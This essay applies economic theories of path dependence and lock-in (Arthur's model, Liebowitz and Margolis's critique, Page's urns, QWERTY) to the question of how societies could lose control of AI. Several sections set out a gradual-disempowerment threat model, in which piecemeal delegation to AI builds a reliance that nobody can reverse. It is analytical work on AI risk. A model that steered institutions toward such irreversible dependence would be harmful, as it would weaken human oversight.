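# Path dependence and technological lock-in as explanations of how societies could lose control of AI

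## Technological determinism, path dependence and the argument about AI

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Such a history can end in lock-in, where leaving an adopted technology would take more money or effort than any single user, and sometimes any group, is willing to spend. Economists developed the two ideas in the 1980s, largely to explain why markets settle on one keyboard layout or railway gauge and then keep it. Some writers on AI risk now use them to explain how people could lose control of AI through many ordinary decisions, each sensible for whoever made it, without any machine seizing power.

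The path-dependence explanation is open to an obvious charge of technological determinism, because a society that slides into a condition nobody wanted sounds like one controlled by its machines. Whether the charge holds depends on what critics mean by the term.

### Determinism, drift and technology out of control

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls this the strong form and contrasts it with a weaker one, in which society also acts on technology but technical momentum has more influence. The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, split the strong form into two hypotheses. The first is that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition behind all its patterns of life, and the second is that changes in technology are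 the most important single source of change in society. Few thinkers have defended both without embarrassment. Winner cites the anthropologist Leslie White as one who did. White pictured a culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social arrangements resting on it, and philosophy on top.

Technological determinism faces two common objections. The first is that nobody can isolate technology as the prime cause of social change, because climate, religion, markets and politics are also at work and shape the technology in turn. Japanese tools, for example, differ from Italian ones that do the same job. The second is that people remain free to decide whether to use a new device. Winner accepts both points but thinks neither settles the matter. When a badly built supertanker breaks up and spreads oil over the beaches, decades of technical and social change lie behind the event. A few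 people made choices that bound many others, and much of the result was nobody's choice, so it is misleading to say that "we" chose the ship's design, the form of the company that owned it, or the wreck.

His best illustration comes from the Skolts, reindeer herders in northern Finland, whom the anthropologist Pertti Pelto studied after snowmobiles arrived there in the 1960s. A schoolteacher brought in the first one for fishing trips. Herders soon saw that the machine let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept them close to their animals. The tame reindeer went wild, and their fertility fell sharply, possibly because the stampeding roundups strained pregnant females. Many families had to sell stock to pay for the machines, fuel and repairs, and a highly equal community quickly became an unequal one. The Skolts had adopted the snowmobile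 deliberately and for good reasons, but they had not chosen these consequences.

Winner suggests that "technological drift" may be a better name for this than determinism, because no law drives the process towards a fixed end. Many technologies, each developed for narrow reasons, interact in ways that no one anticipated, and hardly any institution has the job of steering them.

Drift is one form of what Winner calls autonomous technology, his label for every belief that technology has escaped human control and follows its own course. This belief is separate from determinism, since one can hold that the steam engine remade society and also that its owners knew what they were doing. It can also be used as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed runaway technology for the regime's crimes. Winner rejects the excuse but is interested that audiences found it intelligible.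 He also quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of the Pentagon, who thought the notion a political dead end: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Any account of AI in which nobody is at fault has to answer this objection.

### Structural risk from AI

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) gave one such account in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected to the habit of sorting the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories draw attention to the last step in the causal chain, a malicious user or careless engineer whose better conduct would have prevented the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed also looking at structural risk, which comes from how AI changes incentives and institutions.

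Their example from before AI is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, the European railways helped to cause it because interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Historians still argue over how much this mattered. But if the reading is right, the railways made a catastrophe more likely even though they ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence, which rests on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. If better data processing let one state track another's submarines and missiles, the second state would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and war could follow even without autonomous weapons.

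Social pressures also shape technology. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A more careful engineer might have helped, but the next one would have faced the same pressure.

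From cases like these, Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw their distinctive claim that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour leaves the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set the snow moving. The Uber crash was both an accident and a product of structure, so the categories overlap. According to a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, reserving the term for risks where structural causes are "especially important" makes its boundaries vague. The word also affects how people assign blame. In the LessWrong discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

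So structural risk produces a bad outcome that nobody chose, that no individual could have averted, and for which perhaps nobody is to blame. Readers understandably see this as deterministic. Jedlička makes that charge against two more recent accounts in which AI does its damage gradually, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, who call their hypothesis gradual disempowerment. He objects that every feedback in these scenarios reinforces the danger. Nobody reinterprets what is happening, organises against it or forces a reversal, although many people have tried to resist machinery in these ways, from the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, to the unions in the creative industries that have recently gone on strike over AI.

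The charge of determinism mostly fails against Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Agents acting together may be able to change an outcome that none could change alone, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe end by recommending collective action through shared norms, institutions and treaties, with the Montreal Protocol among their precedents. The charge has more force against the gradual scenarios. A scenario that doesn't account for resistance has a gap, but the gap does not commit its author to determinism. To fill it, the author needs to give a reason to expect resistance to come too late or to fail.

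Competition is one possible reason societies could lose control of AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the former US deputy defence secretary Bob Work, who could imagine his country pursuing autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". If those who refuse a useful tool lose out to those who accept it, rivalry drives adoption in the way strong determinists thought the inner logic of machines did, and it may lead to much the same outcome wherever a society starts. Lock-in is a different reason, and it leaves more room for events to have turned out differently.

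### The island and the two sides of the road

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, introduced the idea with the example of an island where cars all arrive at about the same time. Drivers may use either side of the road and have no preference. At first the split is fairly random. But each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it, because using the same side as others helps avoid collisions. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everybody else chooses it too. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. When the returns arise because users gain from being compatible with one another, as here, they call it a network effect.

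Arthur draws four lessons. The winning side of the road need not be the better one for the island in the long run. The island is locked in to that side, and small inducements will not change this, because no driver would accept a modest subsidy to drive into oncoming traffic. Nobody could have predicted the winning side, even with full knowledge of what drivers wanted, because the outcome may have depended on where the first traffic lights stood or on a dog that ran into the road. Afterwards, it is hard to identify the causes, and it would certainly be a mistake to credit the result to the superiority of the winning side.

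Arthur calls events like the dog and the traffic lights "small events", meaning that they lie outside an observer's knowledge and are too fine for the observer's model to resolve. He allows that someone with infinitely detailed knowledge could have worked out the winning side in advance. Path dependence is therefore compatible with every event having a cause. It denies only that the available technologies and people's preferences are enough to fix the result. If the island's history could start again with the dog asleep, a strong determinist should expect the same outcome, while Arthur would expect drivers to settle on the other side of the road some of the time.

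Many goods do not have increasing returns. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as a country uses more of it, because the good dam sites run out, so it shares the market with other sources. Many other technologies improve as more people adopt them, because engineers learn from each machine in use and make the next version better. In an encyclopedia article on path dependence, Douglas Puffert describes two further conditions that the economist Paul David stressed alongside increasing returns. The parts of a system have to fit one another, as wheels fit track, and people have to have put money or training into it that they cannot easily recover. Puffert calls old equipment that simply lasts a long time the trivial case, since its influence ends when it wears out.

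Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows. Firms and public offices begin handing tasks and decisions to AI systems because doing so is cheaper or faster. Each delegation helps improve the systems and leads other organisations to arrange their work around them, which makes the next delegation more attractive. The people who knew how to do the job retire or move on. At some point many would like to take certain decisions back, but whoever goes first faces a burden that nobody can carry alone. The proposed answer to the charge of determinism is that every step was an ordinary choice, and other early choices might have led elsewhere. This account is coherent, but so far it only describes something that could happen.

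### Suppliers, designs and reliance

The story also changes the subject slightly, because "lock-in" can refer to three different things.

A society can lock in to a supplier, when customers find it too costly to leave one firm and the firm gains power over them. Arthur gives Google's lead over Yahoo and AltaVista as an example in *Increasing Returns*, a short summary of his theory. A society can also lock in to a design, a particular way of building the technology that may belong to nobody. The standard railway gauge persists, for example, even though any manufacturer can make track to it. Finally, a society can lock in to reliance on the technology itself, so that it can no longer do the task without some version of that technology.

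A society can depend on a technology without being locked in to one version or supplier of it. A country could convert its railways to a new gauge and buy its locomotives from a new maker, and the towns along the line would need trains as much as before. Similarly, a market could have a dozen AI companies selling interchangeable products at low prices, which might satisfy a competition authority, while no organisation in it kept the skills, people and equipment to do the work without AI.

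Most of the classic cases concern suppliers and designs. The arguments over typewriter keyboards, video recorders, railway gauges and nuclear reactors are about which version won and whether a better one lost. Chemical pest control is closer to a case of reliance on a technology, because spray that drifts from one farm often makes it impossible for the neighbours to depend on predatory insects. The Skolts' use of snowmobiles is closer still. Once their reindeer had gone wild, only organised groups of snowmobiles could corral them, so the Skolts could freely change their brand of snowmobile but could not return to the old way of herding.

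The claim that societies could lose control of AI is a claim about reliance, and the economic theory helps to explain reliance less than one might expect. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, each adopter's old machine wears out, and because the adopter needs a machine, it must choose one of two replacements. The model can explain why a society ends up with one technology and not its rival, but it assumes that the society will depend on one of them. The argument about AI has to establish that dependence on other grounds.

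### What to ask of a case

Historical cases can still test parts of the argument, provided one puts the same questions to each.

Path dependence requires a contingent start, meaning that an alternative once had a real chance and some event could have gone the other way. If every plausible history leads to the same outcome because the winner was cheaper or better, or because competitors would have punished anyone who refused it, then technological determinism or ordinary economics explains the outcome.

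Returns were increasing if the next adopter gained more from choosing a technology because others had already chosen it. Anyone who claims this should be able to explain how, whether through compatibility, accumulated experience or a supply of trained people. A technology's lasting popularity is not enough to show that returns were increasing.

A locked-in outcome is not necessarily inferior. An island where everyone drives on the left loses nothing if driving on the right would be equally good. The persistence of a technology is not evidence that adopting it was a mistake, and comparing it with a rival that never developed at scale involves a good deal of guesswork. Puffert adds that path dependence can matter even when the total loss is small, because it decides who wins and who loses.

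Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the economists who have pressed the objections to lock-in hardest, call an inferior outcome remediable only if some feasible arrangement would improve on it after counting every cost, including the cost of getting people to move together. They doubt that remediable failures last. But an outcome of AI development can be beyond remedy in their sense and still be a disaster. The gain from reversing it also depends on what people believe about the danger at the time.

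Lock-ins differ in who can end them. On the island, no single driver can switch sides of the road, but a government could switch everyone on the same night. One large firm can end some lock-ins, others take an industry agreement, and some only a state can end. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that when the users are themselves states, as with military AI, no overarching authority exists to order the change.

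## Arthur's model of competing technologies and the objections to it

The economist Alfred Marshall studied industries in which several firms compete and each firm's costs fall as it grows. He showed that one firm would eventually take the whole market, but he could not predict which, because the winner would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". As on Arthur's island, increasing returns meant that the market could settle in more than one way.

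In 1983 Arthur dealt with the difficulty by adding the small events to the model and following adopters one at a time. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued his working paper, the paper took six years and 14 rewrites to get published. The political scientist Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, his introduction to a reprint, writes that the 1989 article had been cited over 13,000 times.

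### A random walk between two barriers

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outmoded one, as steam, electric and petrol engines competed to power the car in the 1890s. Half the adopters are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B, perhaps because their circumstances differ or one type dislikes risk more. Each adopter keeps the old machine until it breaks down, then has to pick A or B at once and stay with it. The payoff depends on the adopter's type and on how many people have already picked the same technology (n_A or n_B).

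| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. With increasing returns, r and s are positive.

Arthur imagines an observer who knows everything in this table and lacks only the order in which the old machines break. To this observer, the next adopter is as likely to be an R as an S, and A's lead over B fully describes the state of the market. While the lead is small, an R-type picks A and raises it by one, and an S-type picks B and lowers it by one. The lead therefore follows a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets one pound on every coin toss.

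The walk ends when one technology's lead outweighs the preference of the agents who favor the other. S-types prefer B, but they choose A once its lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s, the strength of their preference divided by their gain from each earlier adoption. Both types then choose A, so its lead keeps growing and B gains no more adopters. Likewise, both types choose B once its lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. Arthur calls these two limits absorbing barriers.

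In Puffert's numerical version of the model, each adopter gets 10 units of value from the favourite technology and 8 from the other when nobody has adopted either. Each earlier adopter of a technology raises its value by 0.1, so a lead of 20 adopters offsets the 2-unit preference. If ties go to the leader, the market locks in as soon as one technology is 20 ahead. This takes 400 adopters on average, the product of the leads the two technologies need (20 × 20).

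If a market locks in at the 400th adopter, 210 people have chosen one technology and 190 the other. Anyone who looked only at market shares would see a close race, although the outcome would already be settled. The decisive events can come at any point before lock-in, because each adopter shifts A's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points, the 300th as much as the first. If A is 10 adopters ahead, its chance is 75 per cent.

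If R-types instead prefer their favourite by 3 units, they keep choosing A until B leads by 30, while S-types still switch to A when it leads by 20. A's chance of winning is the distance to B's barrier divided by the distance between the two barriers, 30/50 or 0.6, and the average wait before one technology locks in rises to 600 adopters. The observer knows that one technology will take the market and knows the odds, but cannot predict which one will win. B wins four times out of ten, even though A would have given adopters an average of half a unit more each.

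The same people can produce different outcomes if they arrive in a different order. If 20 R-types arrive first and 20 S-types follow, the market locks in to A, and the S-types all adopt it. If the same 40 people arrive alternately, neither technology ever leads by more than one adopter, and the market has not locked in.

### The same adopters under other kinds of returns

With constant returns, r and s are zero, so earlier adoptions do not affect later adopters. R-types always pick A, and S-types always pick B. The lead still fluctuates, but it grows only with the square root of the number of adopters, so A's share settles at one half.

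With diminishing returns, each adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when the best dam sites are used first. An R-type chooses B once too many others have adopted A, and an S-type chooses A once too many have adopted B. These choices keep the lead within limits, which act as reflecting barriers, so the shares again settle at one half. Arthur uses the mathematical term ergodic for a process in which different sequences of small events lead, in all likelihood, to the same final shares.

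| Returns to adoption | A's lead | Final shares | Does the order of arrival decide the shares? | Effect of a small subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Wanders without limit | Half each | No | None |
| Diminishing | Stays between two limits | Half each | No | Changes some later choices |
| Increasing | Crosses a limit and never returns | All to one technology | Yes | None after lock-in |

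The last column shows a problem for a government that wants to keep two such technologies in use, such as road and rail freight. A small subsidy to the one that has fallen behind has no effect, while a large one can swing the whole market to it and drive out the other. Arthur concluded that timing is all-important in such markets but matters little under diminishing returns.

### What Arthur assumed

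Arthur himself listed three simplifications that these results rest on. Adopters cannot wait for a technology to improve, because their old machines have broken. Their payoffs depend only on past adoptions, so they have no reason to guess what others will do next. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can set a price for either one or pay people to try it.

He also checked which other assumptions he could drop. One technology still takes the market when there are more than two to choose from, or when one type of adopter outnumbers the other, although in the second case the random walk drifts in the larger group's favour. The result can fail if the gains from adoption run out. If both technologies stop improving after a while, each at its own level, the market comes to resemble one with constant returns, and both may survive. In Puffert's example, the gain of 0.1 per adopter never shrinks, so anyone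 who applies the model to a real technology has to ask how long its gains from adoption last.

When the technology is a standard, such as which side of the road to drive on, each adopter's payoff depends on later adopters as well as earlier ones. Arthur expected this to make lock-in more likely. A belief about which standard will prevail can be self-fulfilling, "even if founded on very little".

### A worse technology that everybody chooses

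In the basic version of the numerical example, the market's choice does no overall harm because A suits half the adopters and B suits the other half. For the 1989 article, Arthur devised another table, in which all adopters have the same taste, to show a market settling on the wrong technology. The payoff from A is 10 for its first adopter and rises by 0.1 with each adoption. The payoff from B starts at 4 but rises three times as fast.

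| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter would get 10 units from A and 4 from B, so they pick A. The next would get 10.1 from A and still only 4 from B, so they also pick A, as does everyone after them. B never gets a customer and so never improves. Yet if more than 61 people adopt, they would have received more in total had everyone picked B. With 100 adopters, the total is 1,495 units if everyone picks A and 1,885 if everyone picks B.

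Nothing in this table depends on chance. The adopters are identical, so their order makes no difference, and A wins in every rerun. Arthur noted this in the article. Neither table shows a contingent history leading to an inferior outcome, because the first has no inferior outcome and the second has no contingent history. A strong determinist could therefore accept the second table. The version with a 3-unit gap does combine the two features, but its loss of half a unit per adopter is small compared with the losses in the second table.

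### The objection from foresight and ownership

In the second table, adopters choose as if nobody in the economy looked beyond the next adopter. Suppose instead that a firm owns B and can pay people to adopt it, while nobody owns A. The first adopter needs 6 units to be as well off with B as with A, the second needs 5.7, and the twenty-first needs nothing. The payments total 63 units. After that, B is worth more than the 10 units an adopter would get from an untried A, so the firm can start to charge, and it recovers the 63 units by the forty-first adopter.

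If the owner waits until 100 people have adopted A, then A is worth 20 to the next adopter, and the first customer for B needs 16 units from the owner. Winning the market then costs the owner about 435, nearly seven times as much, which is recovered only with the 108th new customer. The move is worth making only if enough adopters are still to come.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, built their 1995 critique on this table. They first asked what its payoffs meant. On one reading, everyone's payoff keeps rising as others join, as it does for telephone owners. B is then the better choice for any group of more than thirty. If all the adopters know the table and expect a large market, all of them choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by switching alone. All of them choosing A is also a Nash equilibrium, because someone who expects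 the other 99 to pick A gets about 20 by joining them and 4 by choosing B alone. So to settle on B, people need to know the table and also have a reason to expect the others to choose B.

On the other reading, which Arthur told them he had intended, each adopter's payoff is fixed on the day of adoption. Liebowitz and Margolis wrote that B pulls ahead once the market reaches fifty adopters, although adding up the payoffs puts the threshold at 61 if they rise smoothly and 70 if they rise in steps of ten adopters. Their main point does not depend on the figure. If later adopters always get more, everyone would rather wait, so something has to prompt the first adopter to move. In Arthur's model, the prompt is the breakdown of the old machine. In real markets, they argued, it usually comes from someone who stands to gain from the later growth and so has an incentive to back the better technology.

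In Liebowitz and Margolis's example, two towns compete for firms, and the table gives what a firm earns from locating near others. A landowner can offer cheap leases to the first arrivals and recover the cost from rents once the town has filled up. If both towns expect 100 firms, the owner of town A can profitably spend up to 1,450 units on inducements, and the owner of town B up to 2,090. (The second figure appears to include an eleventh step by mistake, since the table's ten steps add up to 1,750.) B's owner can therefore outbid A's. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that some landowners will hold out and others will free-ride, but B's owner can be worse than A's at solving these problems and still win. When technologies compete, patents, copyrights and control of a key component can serve the same purpose as land.

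The argument that sponsorship keeps a market from settling on the worse technology works best when both technologies have a sponsor, meaning a firm or state that owns or promotes a technology and can subsidise its early users. If only B has one, sponsorship can lead the market to the worse technology, because the sponsor's profit is a poor guide to the total benefit. In a market of 50 adopters, B's owner could capture the whole market and make a profit of 67.5 units, but the total benefit would be 567.5, compared with 622.5 from an unowned A.

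Arthur had considered ownership in 1983 and thought it a partial remedy. A right like a patent could entitle early users to compensation from later ones. But if the right covers a narrow variant, latecomers will design around it. If it covers a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, it discourages everyone else from exploring that technology.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis also complained that writers on path dependence slid from modest claims to strong ones, and they sorted the claims into three degrees.

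In first-degree path dependence, an early choice shapes later ones and would take some effort or money to reverse, but the path is as good as any other. A man who parts his hair on the left one morning may do so all his life and lose nothing by it. A factory's owners may keep the same power system for decades, having planned for those decades when they chose it.

In second-degree path dependence, people choose as well as they can with what they know, but later discover that another path would have been better. By then, switching is costly. Liebowitz and Margolis do not consider this inefficient in any meaningful sense, because nobody could have done better at the time.

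Third-degree path dependence requires that the outcome be inferior and remediable, a test that Liebowitz and Margolis took from the economist Oliver Williamson. A better arrangement must be feasible now or have been feasible in the past, and people must have failed to use it.

The same table can illustrate different degrees, depending on who knows what. If nobody knows that B improves faster, the choice of A is a second-degree case. It becomes a third-degree case only if somebody does know, or could find out. That person could then profit by buying B cheaply and subsidising its first users. The error lasts only if that person fails to do so and the adopters look no further than their own next payoff. Liebowitz and Margolis thought these conditions very restrictive. They regarded the third degree as the only one that challenges standard economics, and in 1995 they knew of no convincing example.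 They disputed the two usual candidates, the typewriter keyboard and the victory of VHS over Betamax.

Liebowitz and Margolis also thought that no evidence could confirm or refute the claim that a neglected technology would have become better than the one in use. People sometimes say, for example, that electric cars would be better than petrol cars today if engineers had spent the twentieth century on batteries, but this depends on what people would have learned from research that nobody did.

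### What adopters could have known

Defenders of path dependence mostly accept that a well-informed owner would prevent the outcome in the second table, but reply that such owners are rare when a technology is new. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers, said that the approach applied specifically to cases where "expectations are based on limited information". Puffert similarly argues that A may win because adopters and suppliers wrongly believe it will continue to give higher returns. When returns are constant or diminishing, the market reaches the same outcome whatever anyone expects. Foresight matters only when several outcomes are possible, and people have the least of it when a technology is new and its market untested.

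Liebowitz and Margolis would call such a case second-degree path dependence and not pursue it further. That is reasonable if the aim is to find market failures. But for someone who wants to know why a society has the technology it has, most of the interesting cases are likely to be second-degree.

The two sides also disagree about what path dependence is. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) defines a process as path dependent if it is "unable to shake free" of its history, so that the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on the events along the way. The definition does not refer to efficiency. David pointed out that the first and second degrees of path dependence do not separate path-dependent processes from others, since a durable mistake can occur without increasing returns. He also denied that a path-dependent market must be unpredictable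 or must fail.

David's sharpest criticism was of the third degree of path dependence, which he thought incoherent. If everyone in a market knows that they could all move to something better, and that the gain would cover every cost of negotiating and carrying out the move, rational people would already have moved. He wrote that either such situations are extremely rare or economists must admit that irrational forces govern some markets. On this view, Liebowitz and Margolis reported that nobody had found the serious form of path dependence, but their own definition made it impossible to find.

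The criticism is fair to one half of their definition. If people behave rationally, a remediable error that everyone sees and nobody corrects is close to a contradiction. But Liebowitz and Margolis also counted cases where an improvement was feasible in the past, even if it no longer is, and such cases are possible. In the second table, anyone who knew the payoffs at the start could have put the market on B for 63 units. After 100 people have adopted A, a switch raises the total only if more than 161 others are still to come. Otherwise, the mistake can no longer be remedied, although it could have been at the start.

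David stressed the difference between avoiding a mistake and escaping from one. The failure that leads people into a bad position may not be the one that keeps them there. Before lock-in, the people who will later care about the outcome may not know they share an interest, and some may not have been born. Afterwards, everyone concerned may be present and well informed but unable to coordinate a change. An economist who asks only whether escape is worth the expense today overlooks the fact that people might have avoided that expense. David thought this happens all the time on a small scale. For example, programmers who patched old software before the year 2000 were fixing the results of an earlier effort to save space when storing dates, and the national accounts recorded their work as productive investment.

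He added that Liebowitz and Margolis had left out Williamson's distinction between remedies that private parties arrange and remedies that a state imposes. Only a state could make the drivers on Arthur's island change sides, but the order might cost more than it saves.

The degrees also don't account for who gains. In Puffert's first example, the two possible outcomes give the same total payoff, so the case is first-degree and there is nothing to remedy. But if A wins, each S-type gets 2 units less than an R-type who adopts at the same moment, and which group loses depends on the order in which some machines happened to break. When the technologies have sponsors, one sponsor may end up with the profits of an industry and the other with nothing. David and Puffert both think these differences in who gains are reason enough to study path dependence.

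The second table implies that a government should back B at the start, when doing so is cheap. But at that point A returns 10 and B returns 4, and there is no evidence yet that B will improve faster. Arthur suggested that the state might pay to explore promising but unpopular technologies, though he admitted that their eventual returns are hard to judge and that exploring many of them is expensive.

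David preferred a policy of delay, in which governments try to keep the market from settling on one technology until more is known and spend money on finding out. He thought this was nearly the opposite of picking winners. Robin Cowan modelled such a choice in 1991. In his model, each trial of a technology improves it and reveals something about its merits. Private adopters therefore converge on whatever looks good early, while a planner who valued the knowledge would keep experimenting. Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that this was a third-degree failure, at least in principle. Information that nobody has but somebody could buy does not fit clearly into either their second or third degree, and the same will be true of much that people could learn before they hand tasks to AI.

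### Increasing returns without path dependence, and the reverse

Page (2005) argued in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* that neither increasing returns nor path dependence implies the other. Arthur's three regimes, by contrast, give the impression that the two always occur together.

He began by separating two ways in which history can matter. In the first, past events affect each outcome but not the long-run pattern. In early Stuart England, for example, men took turns holding some elected offices, so who held a seat next depended on who had held it last, but over the long run each eligible man held it about equally often. In the second, which is what most writers on lock-in mean, the long-run pattern itself depends on the past.

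Page then compared simple processes in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and adds more balls according to its colour. The standard version, the Polya urn, starts with one maroon ball and one brown, and each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. The proportions eventually settle, but they can settle at any value, depending largely on the early draws.

Page altered the rules so that both colours had increasing returns but the outcome was always the same. A maroon draw adds one maroon ball and one brown. A brown draw adds a large and growing number of brown balls. Because maroon balls are in the minority, adding one of each raises the maroon share, so drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time. Brown still comes to dominate the urn in every history. If one competitor's returns increase fast enough, it wins regardless of small events, so evidence of increasing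 returns is not evidence of path dependence.

To show the converse, that path dependence can occur without increasing returns, he used four colours. A maroon draw adds a red ball, a red draw adds a maroon one, and brown and green are paired in the same way. Drawing any colour makes that colour less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. But if we count red as maroon and green as brown, the process is a Polya urn, and its long-run balance depends on the early draws.

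Increasing returns still exist in the colour example, for each pair of colours, which slightly weakens the claim that path dependence can occur without them. The example is still useful for studying real institutions because it shows that different things can reinforce one another. Page illustrates this with the political scientist Jacob Hacker's history of American health care. Wage controls in the Second World War stopped employers from raising pay but let them add benefits, so some began to offer health insurance. Workers came to expect it, and companies grew up to sell insurance to employers rather than individuals. Each step made the next one easier, although no single choice became more attractive merely through repetition.

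Page thought that other writers had also overlooked the role of exclusion. In Arthur's model each adopter needs exactly one machine, so B loses a customer whenever someone chooses A. If people could cheaply run both, A's improvement would take nothing away from B. Limits on money, time or space can also make one choice rule out another, and Page suspected that these limits explain many cases that others had attributed to increasing returns.

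Page and Arthur disagree about the case that Arthur's model started from. Page argued that petrol, steam and electric cars all had increasing returns around 1900, but that petrol's were much the largest, partly because petrol can be carried in a can and electricity can't. He wrote that if history were rerun a million times, the petrol engine would win every time. Arthur thought the race had been close. In his account, petrol gained its edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol, and their production runs enlarged the lead. Arthur cited a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that a steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional car's, with fuel costs no higher and perhaps lower. The study is some evidence that steam could have become a viable alternative to petrol,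 but it doesn't show that slightly different events in 1897 would have led to that outcome. Page's view that they would not have is plausible, but he offers it only as a judgement.

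## The QWERTY keyboard

The QWERTY layout, named for the first six letters of its top row, is used on nearly every English-language keyboard and has barely changed since the 1870s. Economists have studied it more closely than the early car engine, and they disagree about it in much the same way. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made its history the standard example of path dependence.

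David claimed that QWERTY won because of the order of events in the 1880s and 1890s, so another layout might have won. He also claimed that it is worse than some of its rivals, especially the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in 1936. Either claim could be true without the other, though readers often merge them.

### Typists, offices and a machine that jammed

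Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Each key on his machine swung a metal bar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see the result. Bars that rose in quick succession tended to clash. If one stuck near the printing point, every later keystroke printed the stuck letter again, and the typist saw this only after lifting the carriage. Sholes first put the keys in alphabetical order, then rearranged them by trial and error to reduce the clashes. In 1873 his partner and financier, James Densmore, placed the manufacturing rights with the arms maker Remington, whose mechanics made the last adjustments to the layout.

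The typewriter cost $125 and came out during a depression, and by 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy. David estimated that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs were appearing, and some had no typebars to jam, such as Lucien Crandall's machine, which carried its type on a revolving sleeve. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

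Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s. Typists who had memorised the keys could work much faster than those who hunted for them with a few fingers, but they had memorised one particular layout, and the first instructors taught Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices buying typewriters now had to consider which typists they could hire, and people learning to type had to consider which machines offices owned. Each QWERTY machine sold made QWERTY lessons a little more valuable, and each new QWERTY typist made the machines a little more useful. Typing schools had the same reason to teach the most common layout. Employers had little incentive to break this loop by training staff on another layout, because a typist could take the skill to another firm.

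In Arthur's model of competing technologies, one kind of adopter buys one machine. With typewriters, offices bought the machines and typists learned the layouts, and nobody had designed the two parts as a whole. David assumed, for simplicity, that offices had no preference between layouts, while typists had differing preferences and chose in a random order. The process is then a form of the Polya urn in which one layout eventually takes the whole market. He added that even a small lead would be enough for a layout to win if buyers expected the lead to grow.

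By the mid-1890s, changing a typewriter's layout was becoming cheaper, while retraining typists was becoming more expensive. Makers of typewriters with the Ideal layout could switch them to QWERTY at little cost to attract more customers. Galbraith and Kay (2025) point out in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that Sholes's 1878 patent shows QWERTY in a drawing but claims only the mechanism, so anyone could copy the layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY, by then known as "the Universal", as an alternative to the Ideal. The layout thus spread to typewriters that had never needed it, while engineers were removing the original reason for it.

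### How much slower QWERTY is

David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system was weak. He cited the fact that Dvorak's followers had long held most of the speed records, an Apple advertisement that promised typing 20 to 40 per cent faster on the Dvorak layout, and a US Navy finding from the 1940s that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

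Of the three results, only the Navy's could be strong evidence. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reported finding "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. Their popular version, *Typing Errors* in Reason, describes the search for the Navy report. The Library of Congress and the National Archives could not produce it, and a copy eventually turned up at Dvorak International, an organisation based in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. Liebowitz and Margolis suspected that few people who cited the report had read it.

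In its 1944 trial, the Navy retrained fourteen typists on newly overhauled Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent (the Library of Congress, in *There'll always be a Q-W-E-R-T-Y*, puts it at about 74). A comparison group of eighteen typists took further training on QWERTY, starting from 29 words a minute, and gained 28 per cent.

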